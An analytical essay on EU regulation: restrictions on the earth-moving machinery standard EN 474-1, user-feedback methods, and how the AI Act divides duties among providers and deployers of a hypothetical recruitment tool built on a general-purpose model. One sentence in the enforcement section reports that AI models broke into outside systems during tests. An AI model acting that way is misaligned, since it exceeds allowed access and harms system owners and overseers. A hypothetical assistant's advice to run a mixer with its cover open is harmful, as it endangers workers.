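CECE argued that the loss of the presumption did not make any machine dangerous or non-compliant. In its view, the Commission had only decided that it was doubtful whether the standard fully met the requirements. Manufacturers might need to do more than the standard's minimum, and many had long done so. No authority in Europe had taken safeguard action against an earth-moving machine over visibility, and the objection had not come from the authorities.

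CECE is right that the decision condemned no particular machine. The warning in January 2015 changed what every manufacturer had to prove, but a machine already fitted with good cameras was still safe, and one built only to the minimum was still weak.

The Commission concluded that machines built to the standard did not let the driver see enough to work without risk. The lack of safeguard actions is poor evidence of safety, because an authority that wanted to withdraw an excavator had to presume at the start that it complied, and so had to challenge the standard as well as the machine. Many authorities also lack the means for such a dispute. In the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the Commission gives authorities' lack of resources as one reason for revising the law on market surveillance.

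CECE's position was that employers should deal with poor visibility on excavators already in use, which follows from the division of duties between manufacturer and employer. It said that older machines needed modification only if a risk assessment for a particular site showed it was necessary. An employer could keep people on foot away from the machine, post someone to guide the driver, or buy a camera. CECE advised owners to do a full risk assessment before adding visibility aids, which is sensible because a badly placed monitor can block part of the driver's view.

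An employer could do this only if it knew about the blind spot. A manufacturer that trusted the standard might not have recognised the blind spot, and so might not have mentioned it in the manual. The public warning was a notice in the Official Journal about a numbered clause of the standard, and few building contractors read the Journal.

### Restrictions from 2015 to 2023

After the objection, the standards bodies needed three more editions to get EN 474-1 back on the list without restrictions. The series has a general part, EN 474-1, and a separate part for each kind of machine, and a manufacturer needs both for the presumption of conformity. EN 474-5, the part for hydraulic excavators, caused much of the trouble.

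| Commission decision | Edition of EN 474-1 | Restriction on visibility | Restriction on quick couplers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | 2006, as amended in 2013 | all earth-moving machines | none |
| March 2019 | 2006, as amended in 2018 | hydraulic excavators | none |
| October 2021 | 2006, as amended in 2019 | unclear | hydraulic excavators and backhoe loaders |
| April 2022 | 2006, as amended in 2019 | hydraulic excavators | hydraulic excavators and backhoe loaders |
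| July 2023 | 2022 | none | none |

The 2018 amendment improved visibility enough for the Commission to limit its restriction to hydraulic excavators. CEN then amended the standard again, and the Commission concluded in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1813* (2021) that it could lift the visibility restriction.

While examining this amendment, member states' representatives raised a new concern about quick couplers, which let a driver switch quickly from a bucket to a grab or another tool. Some excavators change tools every day. If the coupler does not lock properly, the tool can fall off. Member states had recorded what the Commission called "a high number of serious injuries and fatalities" from incorrectly locked tools. The standard did not require an active system to warn the driver or monitor the lock.

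The Commission therefore added a restriction on couplers for excavators and for backhoe loaders, which have a loading shovel at the front and a digging arm at the back. But it based this restriction on the two visibility requirements, even though a driver with an excellent view can still lift an unlocked bucket. A manufacturer reading the decision could not easily tell whether the Commission still objected on visibility grounds.

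In October 2021, the Commission expressly concluded that it could lift the visibility restriction for excavators. Six months later, in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/621* (2022), it admitted that its earlier text "confuses two separate shortcomings". It put the couplers under the requirements on safe design and falling objects, and restored the visibility restriction. It did not explain why it had reversed its conclusion.

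The October decision had also replaced the 2018 version immediately. To give manufacturers time to adapt, the Commission put the 2018 version back on the list until October 2022, with effect from the day it had been removed. This retroactively gave companies that followed the older version a presumption of conformity for the almost six months it had been off the list.

CEN then replaced the whole series. The Commission accepted the 2022 edition of EN 474-1 without restriction in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2023/1586* (2023), which took effect that August. The Commission stated that the new edition satisfied the safety requirements but gave no details about visibility or couplers. Manufacturers could keep using the old edition, with both of its restrictions, until 2 February 2025.

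Excavators thus lacked the full presumption for visibility for about eight and a half years, and most other earth-moving machines lacked it for about four. That is a long time to repair one clause, although the restriction at least stopped manufacturers from relying on that clause in the meantime.

### A load test that manufacturers could not carry out

The 2022 edition also soon needed a correction, for a different reason. Clause 4.12.7 requires tests to check that a machine is fit to lift loads, including static tests at 125% of certain loads and dynamic tests at 110%. BSI (2022), the British standards body, recorded that its committee had voted against the whole standard because of these tests. BSI had to publish it anyway because it is a member of CEN.

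Some machines have a built-in limit that stops them from lifting more than their maximum load. The limit makes them safer but also prevents testing at 125% of that load. CEN's experts drafted an amendment, but in October 2025 CECE complained that the approval process had stalled it.

According to CECE, staff at the standards bodies first checked the entire document, although the amendment concerned one clause. A consultant who assesses draft standards for the Commission then rejected the amendment because it lacked some requirements for control systems, but this objection later proved mistaken. A second consultant rejected it for other reasons and wanted CEN to update references throughout the series, which meant revising all thirteen parts. The second consultant also wanted to move the load test into the parts for individual machines, contrary to CEN's editorial rules. CEN had amended the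 2006 edition six times without reopening the other parts.

CECE has an interest in quick approval, and the paper presents only CECE's side. Careful checks are also useful, because the visibility problem arose from how EN 474-1 interacted with another part of the series. But contradictory assessments do not make anyone safer, and if a small amendment requires thirteen revisions, experts may put off correcting a dangerous clause just as they would an impractical one.

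The Commission solved the immediate problem itself in March 2026. In *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/546* (2026), it kept EN 474-1 on the list but instructed readers to replace the two test values. Manufacturers may now test at 100% of the load, and must go higher, up to 125% or 110%, only as far as the machine can lift. The change is labelled a restriction in the Official Journal, like the warning of 2015, but it relaxes a requirement, whereas the warning made manufacturers do more. It also came close to rewriting the standard, and it took five months from CECE's complaint.

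In October 2026 the Commission proposed wider changes to speed up standardisation and give smaller companies more representation, as EUbusiness reported in *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

### Where the standard stands now

Until 20 January 2027, a manufacturer who follows EN 474-1:2022 and the part of EN 474 for its type of machine has a presumption of conformity for visibility and quick couplers, and can use the corrected load tests. On that date, the Machinery Regulation replaces the old law, and *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) repeals the entire list of standards under the old law.

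The standards need new references under the Regulation. In April 2026 the Commission was finishing a review of about 670 standards and intended to restrict any that do not cover new requirements, such as those on AI. The draft amendment to the excavator standard, CEN's *EN 474-1:2022/prA1*, would add a sentence excluding autonomous mobile machinery from the standard. A manufacturer of a driverless excavator would then need another basis for a presumption of conformity.

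Restrictions have become more common. In August 2023, five of the list's 700 entries for particular kinds of machine had restrictions. By March 2026, fourteen entries did. The newly restricted standards include one for lifting devices on refuse lorries, because it did not adequately protect workers from becoming entangled while clearing up spilt rubbish. In April 2026, France was pursuing a formal objection to a standard for ride-on lawnmowers, citing data on accidents in which the machines had overturned. At expert group meetings, some governments supported stricter stability requirements and others wanted more discussion.

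### Asking the people who use the machines

The petitions reached the Commission only after people had died. Drivers and the workers around them had probably known for years where an excavator's blind spots were, but they had no regular way to get that knowledge to the committee that wrote the standard.

The Feedback method is an attempt to create such a route. It collects detailed accounts from skilled users of how they really work with a machine, including the parts of the job that the manual does not mention, and turns them into recommendations for those who write standards. Unlike the reports of serious incidents that the AI Act requires, it does not depend on an accident. ISO's *Ergonomics methods* (2024) sets out the steps:

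1. Select a machine to investigate.
2. Collect the documents about it and prepare a dossier.
3. Find companies that use the machine regularly.
4. Inspect the workplaces.
5. Hold meetings in which skilled users reconstruct the work task by task.
6. Write a report of each group's results and have them validated.
7. Combine the results in a final technical report.

For an excavator, the dossier would include EN 474-1 and the manual. Inspectors would visit sites where the machine digs, loads lorries and lowers pipes. In the meetings, drivers might explain that someone usually has to stand in the trench, on the side where the arm blocks the driver's view, to guide the pipe. A designer could then work out where a camera would help, and a standards committee could check whether its test covers that position.

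The method came from trade union research. *A European system to improve machinery safety by drawing on users' experience* (Boy, 2006) summarises a seminar at which the unions' research institute presented it after five years of work. The first study covered woodworking machines in Italy, and the second covered forklifts in Germany and Italy. A larger forklift project followed in Finland, France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom.

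Researchers later applied the method to angle grinders and combine harvesters. Over about ten years, some 250 users in seven countries took part in almost 30 groups. Most were workers, but some were employers or technicians. All the machines had the CE marking, and their manufacturers had followed the relevant standards, so the standards had not prevented the problems that users described.

The forklift groups identified four pedal layouts. In the first, the driver chooses the direction by hand and accelerates with the right foot, as in a car. In the second, the left foot selects the direction. In the third, the right foot both selects the direction and accelerates, and in the fourth, both feet do both jobs. A driver who moves from one truck to another can easily press the wrong pedal. Each layout may be reasonable on its own truck, and the hazard appears only when a warehouse has several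 makes. ISO's document recommends that the standard for forklift controls fix the position of the main pedals.

CEN adopted the method as a technical report in December 2015, and ISO published it almost unchanged as a technical specification in September 2024. Neither document requires a standards committee to consult users, and a manufacturer gains no presumption of conformity by consulting them.

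ISO says the method gives highly repeatable results. That is useful because a committee can dismiss one driver's complaint more easily than the same complaint from groups in several countries. But the groups can agree and still miss a serious hazard. Skilled users can become so used to a danger that they stop mentioning it, much as the German operators played down the risk of disabled guards. The method also relies on people who have mastered the machine, and beginners may make different mistakes. The workplace inspections can catch some of what the groups miss.

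### Problem sheets in France

France collects similar information through its accident insurance system. When prevention specialists come across a hazard in a machine's design, they can describe it on a problem sheet, a form that EUROGIP helped set up to support market surveillance. Unlike a Feedback study, a sheet starts from a particular problem, and it can lead to action against a manufacturer as well as to a change in a standard.

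EUROGIP's *“Experience feedback” for safer machinery* (2016) breaks down the sheets that concerned European standards. In almost 40% of cases, no specific standard existed for the type of machine. In almost 30%, the standard contained a suitable measure but the manufacturer had not applied it. In more than 20%, the standard contained an inadequate measure, and EN 474-1 would have belonged to this category.

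These figures suggest that inadequate clauses account for only a minority of the problems. Writing new standards would help in more cases than fixing those clauses, and enforcement would help where manufacturers ignored a good clause. But EUROGIP does not say how many sheets the percentages are based on, and the specialists reported problems they happened to find, so the shares may not be typical of machines in general.

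### Evidence that standards or accidents changed

There is good evidence that the objection changed EN 474-1. KANBrief reported that the discussion about limiting the presumption had sped up the revision, and the Commission narrowed its restriction after the 2018 amendment. The authorities' demands gave the committees a specific list to work from. The loss of the presumption gave manufacturers, who take part in writing standards, a commercial reason to finish the work.

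The evidence for the Feedback method is weaker. ISO's document includes recommended amendments to the 2009 standard for combine harvesters, and a new edition of that standard appeared in 2017, but this does not show that the users' recommendations caused any of the changes. EUROGIP says the French sheets have made it possible to improve existing standards and bring manufacturers into compliance, but it does not name the standards or the machines.

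No source gives evidence that any of these measures reduced accidents. Because older excavators stay on building sites for many years, a comparison would have to separate machines built before and after each revision. It would also have to account for changes in how employers organise their sites.

There is hardly any data for such a comparison. In April 2026 a contractor analysing accidents with high-risk machinery for the Commission reported that national figures were inconsistent, lacked detail and were compiled in different ways. Industry representatives and member states wanted the study to establish whether the machine had been at fault in each accident. That cannot be established from an accident record that reads only "struck by excavator", because it leaves out what the driver could see.

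## A recruitment tool built on a general-purpose model

Drivers and building workers could learn an excavator's blind spots from experience, but job applicants will probably never know that a faulty recruitment tool marked them down, because rejected applicants do not see how the tool ranked anyone else. Somebody in the supply chain therefore has to look for the fault, and the AI Act divides that work among three companies.

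Suppose a chain of bakeries advertises for shop managers and receives 200 applications. It uses a tool that reads each application, scores it out of 100 and ranks the applicants. A small software company makes the tool but has not trained its own language model. The tool sends each application, with a job description and scoring instructions, to a general-purpose model that a much larger company runs on its own computers.

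In the Act's terms, the large company is the model provider, the software company is the system provider and the bakery chain is the deployer. The tool is a high-risk AI system. Annex III lists the uses that make a system high-risk, and the European Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example. A system can be exempt if it only does a minor preparatory task, such as converting applications to a standard format, but not if it profiles people. Scoring applicants on how well they are likely to do a job is profiling.

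### What the model provider must hand over

Article 53 requires the model provider to document its model, keep the documentation up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into their systems. The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act.

Annex XII sets the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can go into, the provider's acceptable use policy, the licence, the model's architecture and number of parameters, and the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs. The provider must also describe the type and origin of the training data and how it curated the data, for example by filtering.

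Annex XI has a longer list of what the model provider must document for the authorities, who receive it on request. This list includes the provider's methods for detecting identifiable biases in its data, which Annex XII leaves out. The software company is therefore entitled to know how long an application the model can read, but has no express right to know how the model provider looked for bias. It could reasonably argue that Article 53 entitles it to this information because it needs it to meet its own duties, but the model provider can reply that the Act also protects its trade secrets. The maker of a robot arm can likewise keep its technical file from the customer.

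Model providers must also publish a summary of the content they used for training. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this applies even to free and open-source models, though providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025. Providers of open-source models are otherwise exempt from the documentation duties described above, unless the model is advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The software company might learn from a summary that the model was trained on public web pages, but not whether it scores some applicants lower than others.

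### What the system provider must do

The software company has the heaviest duties because it decides what the tool is for. The main requirements, in Articles 9 to 15, cover risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Paul and Nandy, 2026, *Governance-as-Code*).

Risk management follows almost the same order as in machinery law, from safer design to informing the deployer, and it likewise covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. Such misuse surely includes a busy recruiter interviewing the top ten applicants without opening the other 190 applications.

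The company must examine its data for possible biases and take measures against them. It is less clear how far this duty extends to data the model provider used. Paul and Nandy say that a company building on someone else's model relies on the published training summary and documents only the layers it controls. For the recruitment tool, those layers would be any data the company used to adapt the model and any reference documents the tool looks up.

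The instructions for use must state how accurate the tool is and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. As with the noise figure in a machine's manual, the buyer needs this information before choosing a product and can hardly produce it alone. The company must also design the tool so that a person can interpret its output and overrule it.

Before selling the tool, the company must draw up a technical file and a declaration of conformity, register the tool in an EU database and apply the CE marking. The company assesses the tool's compliance itself. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, biometric systems are currently the only Annex III use that involves an independent assessor. As with the dough mixer, the CE marking on a recruitment tool will therefore mean only that its maker considers it compliant.

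The company has little technical guidance for this assessment. The Act requires "appropriate" levels of accuracy and robustness without giving numbers, and the standards that should supply the detail are late. According to the European Parliament, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. For now, a company that finds a small difference between men's and women's scores must decide for itself whether the difference is acceptable.

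### The agreement between them

Article 25(4) could fill some of the gaps in Annex XII. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25* requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies it with a model to make a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other assistance the system provider needs to comply fully. The software company could use this agreement to ask for the results of the model provider's bias tests, or for advance notice of a new version.

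It may not get them, because the model provider may have thousands of customers on the same standard terms, and Article 25(4) contains no default terms for companies that cannot agree. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may publish template contract terms, but they would be voluntary. Buyers of large printing presses obtained good noise data by insisting on it in their contracts, but a bakery buying one mixer could not. Most companies that build on general-purpose models probably have bargaining power closer to the bakery's.

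Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of free and open-source components from the written agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose model. If the software company downloads an open model, it therefore apparently needs a written agreement with the model's developer. That developer may not know the software company exists, and Article 53 may excuse it from documenting the model. The licence is a kind of written agreement, but open-source licences rarely require the developer to provide any help.

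Many supply chains also have more than three links. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the roles in the Act suggest. The software company might buy access to the model through a cloud company, and the owner of a jobs website might sell the finished tool under its own name. Unless a contract allocated the duties differently, the website's owner would then become the provider under Article 25(1), even though it might know nothing about how the tool works.

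### What the employer must do

Article 26 requires the bakery chain, as deployer, to use the tool according to its instructions. The chain must assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, so a trainee who isn't allowed to change the shortlist would not qualify. It must make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also keep any of the tool's automatic logs under its control for at least six months.

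The chain must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them. An employer must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at the workplace, which matters here if existing staff apply for promotion. This duty to inform is weaker than the Framework Directive's duty to consult workers when planning new technology, though the duty to consult still applies to health and safety.

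Article 26 improves on machinery law in one respect. Under the worker protection directives, a bakery that discovers a fault in its mixer has no general duty to tell the manufacturer. But if the chain has reason to think that the recruitment tool presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the market surveillance authority and stop using the tool. It must also report serious incidents, which include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination. The software company must collect and analyse information about the tool's use. On paper, these duties provide the feedback from user to supplier that was missing at Peltitarvike, although the chain can report only the problems it notices.

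### Duties in force and duties postponed

These duties do not start together.

| Duty | Who owes it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Information for system providers (Article 53) | model provider | 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Support for staff's understanding of AI (Article 4) | system provider and deployer | February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| High-risk requirements for the tool (Articles 9 to 17) | system provider | 2 December 2027 |
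| Written agreement (Article 25(4)) | system provider and its suppliers | 2 December 2027 |
| Oversight, monitoring and informing people (Article 26) | deployer | 2 December 2027 |

The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026. The European Union postponed them because standards were late and many countries had not set up their authorities in time. These are sound practical reasons, but the delay means the model provider must supply information to a company that does not yet have to use it.

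The postponement may last much longer for some tools. If a provider has lawfully put at least one unit of a type of high-risk system on the market before the deadline, it may go on selling that type without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A software company that launches its tool in November 2027 therefore has a reason to leave the design alone afterwards, including parts it should improve.

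Under machinery law, employers had to bring existing machines up to a set of minimum requirements. The AI Act has no such minimum for an old recruitment tool that a private employer uses.

In the meantime, EU equal treatment law still forbids discrimination in recruitment on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability and age, whether a person or a program draws up the shortlist. But it mostly takes effect after somebody complains, while the AI Act's requirements would make companies look for discrimination beforehand.

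### Who could notice an unequal ranking

Suppose the tool scores applications out of 100 and gives women two points less than men for equally good applications. Men's scores average 60 and women's 58, each with a standard deviation of 10 and a roughly normal distribution. The chain interviews everyone who scores above 73, which is about 9.7% of the men and 6.7% of the women. The two-point difference reduces women's chance of an interview by nearly a third because the cut-off is high and few applicants score near the top.

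The chain would probably not notice. If half of its 200 applicants are women, it can expect to interview about ten men and seven women, a gap that chance alone often produces. To have an 80% probability of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, it would need roughly this many applicants of each sex:

7.85 × (0.097 × 0.903 + 0.067 × 0.933) / 0.03² ≈ 1,300

The calculation also assumes that the men and women who apply are equally good candidates. In practice they may not be, so even an employer with thousands of applicants can't infer bias from its interview rates alone.

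The software company can run a much more sensitive test by submitting the same application twice and changing only the name. Paul and Nandy use a version of this method, called counterfactual probing, in which they change only one demographic detail in a request and check whether the output changes significantly. If the difference within each pair averages two points, with a standard deviation of five, the company needs about 7.85 × 5² / 2² ≈ 49 pairs to detect it. It could write those in a week without using any real applicant's data.

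Paul and Nandy tried their set of automated checks, which includes this one, on an advisory chatbot and a system that writes content. The checks found everything that a manual expert audit had found, with about 75% less work. This suggests that repeated testing need not take much work, but neither system was for recruitment, and matching one audit does not show that the checks would catch what an auditor misses.

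A single test before launch is not enough, because small changes can alter the results. In a hypothetical example from Paul and Nandy, a financial advice chatbot's rate of invented answers rises from 4% to 9% after its owner updates the documents it looks up. The model is the same, so nothing triggers a new conformity assessment. The bakery chain could similarly change its tool's results by adding "must have an unbroken career history" to the job description. This would lower the scores of people who took time off to care for children, and a test that only changed names would miss it.

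The model provider can run name tests too, and it has the most computing power and expertise. But it does not know the software company's scoring instructions or the bakery's job description, and a model that treats two names alike in one task may not do so in another. The provider must document its methods for detecting bias, but Article 53 does not require it to test the model for recruitment.

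Providers of the most advanced models must also assess systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes threats to fundamental rights among these. How much this duty requires is disputed. Seven members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act objected that the third draft of the Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose models made assessing various risks to fundamental rights "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. If many employers used the same model, the same kind of applicant could be rejected by all of them, a large-scale harm that no single employer could see.

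Privacy rules complicate testing on real outcomes. Checking whether the tool disadvantages an ethnic minority requires knowing which applicants belong to it. Since 2026 the AI Act has allowed model providers, deployers and providers of high-risk systems to use such sensitive data to detect and correct bias when nothing else would work. Model providers and deployers do not have to run these checks. Anyone who does run them may not pass the data to anyone else, so the chain could not send its applicants' ethnic origins to the software company, which has the expertise. Sex and age do not count as sensitive data in this sense, so bias involving them is easier to check.

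From December 2027 the software company is therefore both best placed to detect the fault and most clearly obliged to look for it, so the Act allocates this part of the work sensibly. The bakery chain must also monitor the tool, but on the basis of the instructions it receives. If these do not explain how to check for unequal scores, the chain will have little reason to suspect that the scores are unequal.

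### An employer that uses a general chatbot instead

To save money, the bakery chain might do without the tool and have a manager paste the 200 applications into a general chatbot and ask for the best ten. Nobody has designed or tested the chatbot for this use, or written instructions for it.

Article 25(1) makes an organisation the provider of a high-risk system in three situations: it puts its own name on such a system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The third situation expressly includes general-purpose AI systems. If the chain turns a chatbot into a recruitment tool, it can therefore take on all the duties the software company would have had, from the risk assessment to the CE marking. The chain is as unlikely to carry out these duties properly as it would be to certify a press brake properly.

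Who is responsible depends largely on the chatbot's intended purpose, meaning the use its provider specifies in instructions, advertising and technical documentation. If the provider advertises the chatbot for ranking applicants, the chain has not changed that purpose, and the chatbot's provider is responsible for a high-risk system. If the terms of use forbid recruitment, the chain has clearly gone beyond the intended purpose. Many chatbots probably fall between these cases because their providers advertise help with any office task without mentioning hiring.

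It is also uncertain whether a manager who asks a system a single question changes its purpose or only misuses it. A written procedure for ranking every application with the same saved instructions looks much more like a new recruitment tool. An authority would also find such a procedure easier to prove, whereas the chain's head office may not know that a manager asked a single question.

When the chain becomes the provider, Article 25(2) releases the chatbot's original provider from that role for this use, but the original provider must still cooperate. The 2026 amendment specifies that this includes supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. With that help, a capable employer might manage a reasonable assessment.

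But the original provider owes none of it if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use could be enough. A machine manufacturer cannot avoid its duties so easily by forbidding a predictable misuse, and ranking applicants is about as predictable as a baker reaching into the bowl.

The exclusion is defensible, because a chatbot has too many possible uses for its provider to help every customer certify one. The threat of becoming a provider may also persuade employers to buy a tested tool. But it will not persuade employers who have never heard of the rule, and they are the most likely to paste applications into a chatbot. If they do, all the duties fall on the employer, which knows less about the system than the chatbot's original provider, and the original provider has used the exclusion to avoid having to explain it.

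The chain might still argue that it has become a system provider and is therefore entitled to the documentation that Article 53 reserves for them. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires anyone who complains about missing information to explain why they qualify. A bakery that only typed into another company's chatbot would find that difficult.

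Supervision is also split. If the same company makes the chatbot and the model inside it, the AI Office supervises both, while a national authority supervises the bakery chain. A national authority that suspects a problem with the chatbot itself can ask the AI Office to act. Under the 2026 amendments, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will, and by then the chain will have filled its vacancies.

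### Whether the documentation arrives

The Code of Practice gives model providers a practical way to meet Article 53. Its transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, which marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or system providers. A company that signs the Code promises to give system providers the items marked for them and to answer requests for further necessary information within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. This deadline makes the Code more useful to the software company than Annex XII alone.

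The Code is voluntary, and following it does not bring a presumption of conformity. The European Parliament says only harmonised standards can do that, although the European Commission presents the Code as a comparable tool. Most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed it, according to the Commission, but signing is only a promise to supply the information.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers over model providers. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* explains that a further regulation, in force since 10 August, governs how providers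 must grant access and how the Commission may appoint independent experts. With such access, the Commission could in principle run its own name tests on a model.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler represents model providers and had found supervision very cooperative until then. He thinks the requests show that the Office now expects companies to have their documentation ready. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests and that a Commission spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright. The Commission did not name the companies.

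Security incidents dominated this first round. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since questioned both companies about safety incidents. These incidents deserve urgent attention, but the software company needs to know whether anyone is checking the information that model providers give their customers, and questions about safety and copyright do not establish that.

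The Commission will depend partly on complaints. A system provider that does not receive the information it is due can complain through a channel that opened at about the same time as enforcement began. The Commission promises confidentiality, but the complainant must give its name and enough detail to support the allegation. A small company whose only product runs on the model may hesitate to accuse a supplier that could cut off its access, and it might reasonably fear that the details would reveal its identity.

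The AI Office also has limited staff for this work. Shortly before enforcement began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

The NOMAD survey found that many machinery manuals lacked the required noise figures, which is a reason for caution. The researchers found this by collecting the manuals. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the exercise for AI models, because model providers owe the Annex XII documentation to their business customers but need not publish it. The AI Office could do so by asking a sample of system providers what they received and comparing it with the form. This would cost little and would not require any company to make an accusation.

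### Whether product safety law is a good template

A manufacturer of dough mixers begins its risk assessment by determining what the machine is for, and the machine stays much the same after delivery. Critics of the AI Act's design doubt that a law that assumes a defined purpose and a stable product can work for a model with no particular purpose.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) uses testing to explain the difficulty. If a program is trained only to predict which borrowers will repay, evaluators can test it by comparing its predictions with what borrowers actually did. They know what the program should achieve and what inputs it will receive, and others can repeat the test. A general-purpose model is trained on a broader task, such as predicting missing words, so evaluators have to test general abilities, often with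 multiple-choice questions. The results may be a poor guide to how the model will perform in a particular use.

Wang and colleagues think rules for the model itself have the same problem. The model may rank applicants, write children's stories and draft contracts, and these uses have different risks. Regulators who want one rule for all of them tend to rely on technical properties such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it. These are easy to measure but predict harm poorly, so the resulting rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Annex XII fits this description fairly well. The software company can learn almost nothing from the number of parameters about how the model will treat a woman who applies to manage a bakery.

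Defenders of the template can answer that nobody has to know every use in advance, because the duties can follow knowledge and control, as they do in other supply chains. The model provider knows how it trained the model, the software company knows what the tool is for, and the bakery chain knows whom it rejected. Each can answer for its own part, provided it passes on what the others need. Paul and Nandy divide the documentation into layers in this way. In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) also analyses the duties by role, and separates companies that adapt a model from those that only build it into a product.

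The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Wang and colleagues recommend regulating uses, their effects, and the whole chain of events that leads to harm. For recruitment, the Act already does much of this, because its strictest requirements apply to the tool, not the model. The product safety template suits the tool reasonably well, since the tool has a known purpose and its maker can test it against that purpose. The critics have a stronger case about the model, and about the chatbot, which has no known purpose until a manager types a question.

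Knowledge and control do not always belong to the same company, either. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) note in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* that providers often keep a model on their own computers even after a customer has adapted it, and charge for each use. A supplier of electric motors has little to do with a motor once it is inside a mixer, but the model provider runs its model every time the bakery chain ranks an applicant and can update it for every customer at once. However, the provider does not know how the chain fills its vacancies. The software company knows more about the purpose but controls only the instructions around the model.

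This is a reason to strengthen the flow of information, which is where the Act is weakest. It leaves bias-detection methods out of Annex XII, relies on small companies to negotiate written agreements with large ones, and lets a chatbot's provider opt out of helping with a use it could easily have predicted. Adding bias-detection methods and test results to Annex XII would be a modest change, since model providers must already document the methods for the authorities. The software company would still have to test its own tool, but it would know better what to look for.

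## A general-purpose model changed by another company

The company behind the recruitment tool left the model unchanged and controlled only the instructions given to it. Many companies go further and fine-tune an existing model, which means training it again on their own material.

A language model consists largely of parameters, billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text. The model provider sets them in a long first round of training on an enormous amount of text, which gives the model its general abilities. Fine-tuning then adjusts them with a much smaller set of chosen examples. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) explains that both stages use the same basic operations and differ only in the amount of training, the type of data and the effect.

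Suppose a software company wants to sell bakeries an assistant that answers questions about their machines. It fine-tunes a general-purpose model on repair manuals and on thousands of answers by service technicians. The assistant becomes much better at diagnosing a noisy mixer. But the technicians wrote for one another and rarely mentioned danger, so the fine-tuned model rarely mentions it either. When a baker asks how to clean behind the mixer's arm, the assistant explains how to keep the arm turning with the cover open.

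The original model might have refused or added a warning. Its provider can say that it tested the model it released and that someone else changed it. The software company can reply that it only fine-tuned the model on a few thousand answers and cannot examine how the model works. Under machinery law, whoever substantially modifies a machine becomes its manufacturer. According to the AI Act's preamble, fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act does not specify how much fine-tuning that takes.

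### The one-third rule

The European Commission filled this gap in July 2025 with its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a model provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is training compute, the number of basic arithmetic operations that training takes. The company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

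Suppose the original provider used 3 × 10^25 operations. The line is then at

3 × 10^25 ÷ 3 = 10^25 operations.

If the software company's fine-tuning takes 10^21 operations, it uses one ten-thousandth of that amount.

The guidelines approximate the training compute of many language models as 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Fine-tuning doesn't normally change the number of parameters, so it cancels out when the two amounts of compute are compared. The company therefore exceeds the threshold only if it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original provider did. If the provider used 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is 5 trillion. The software company's 10^21 operations correspond to about 500 million tokens, or several thousand books.

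In one of its examples, the Commission assumes a chip that performs 150 trillion useful operations per second. Eight such chips would finish the software company's fine-tuning in about ten days but would take about 260 years to reach the threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet its criterion and expects more to do so as companies use more compute to modify models.

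An earlier draft was much stricter. It set the threshold at about 3 × 10^21 operations, according to *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*, a summary by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. For the model in this example, the final threshold is more than 3,000 times higher.

The Commission does not seem to have revised the guidelines since. Its page for them gives the date as 18 July 2025 and mentions no revision. Another law firm, Mayer Brown (2026), dates them to 18 July 2026, but it probably got the year wrong, since that day was a Saturday.

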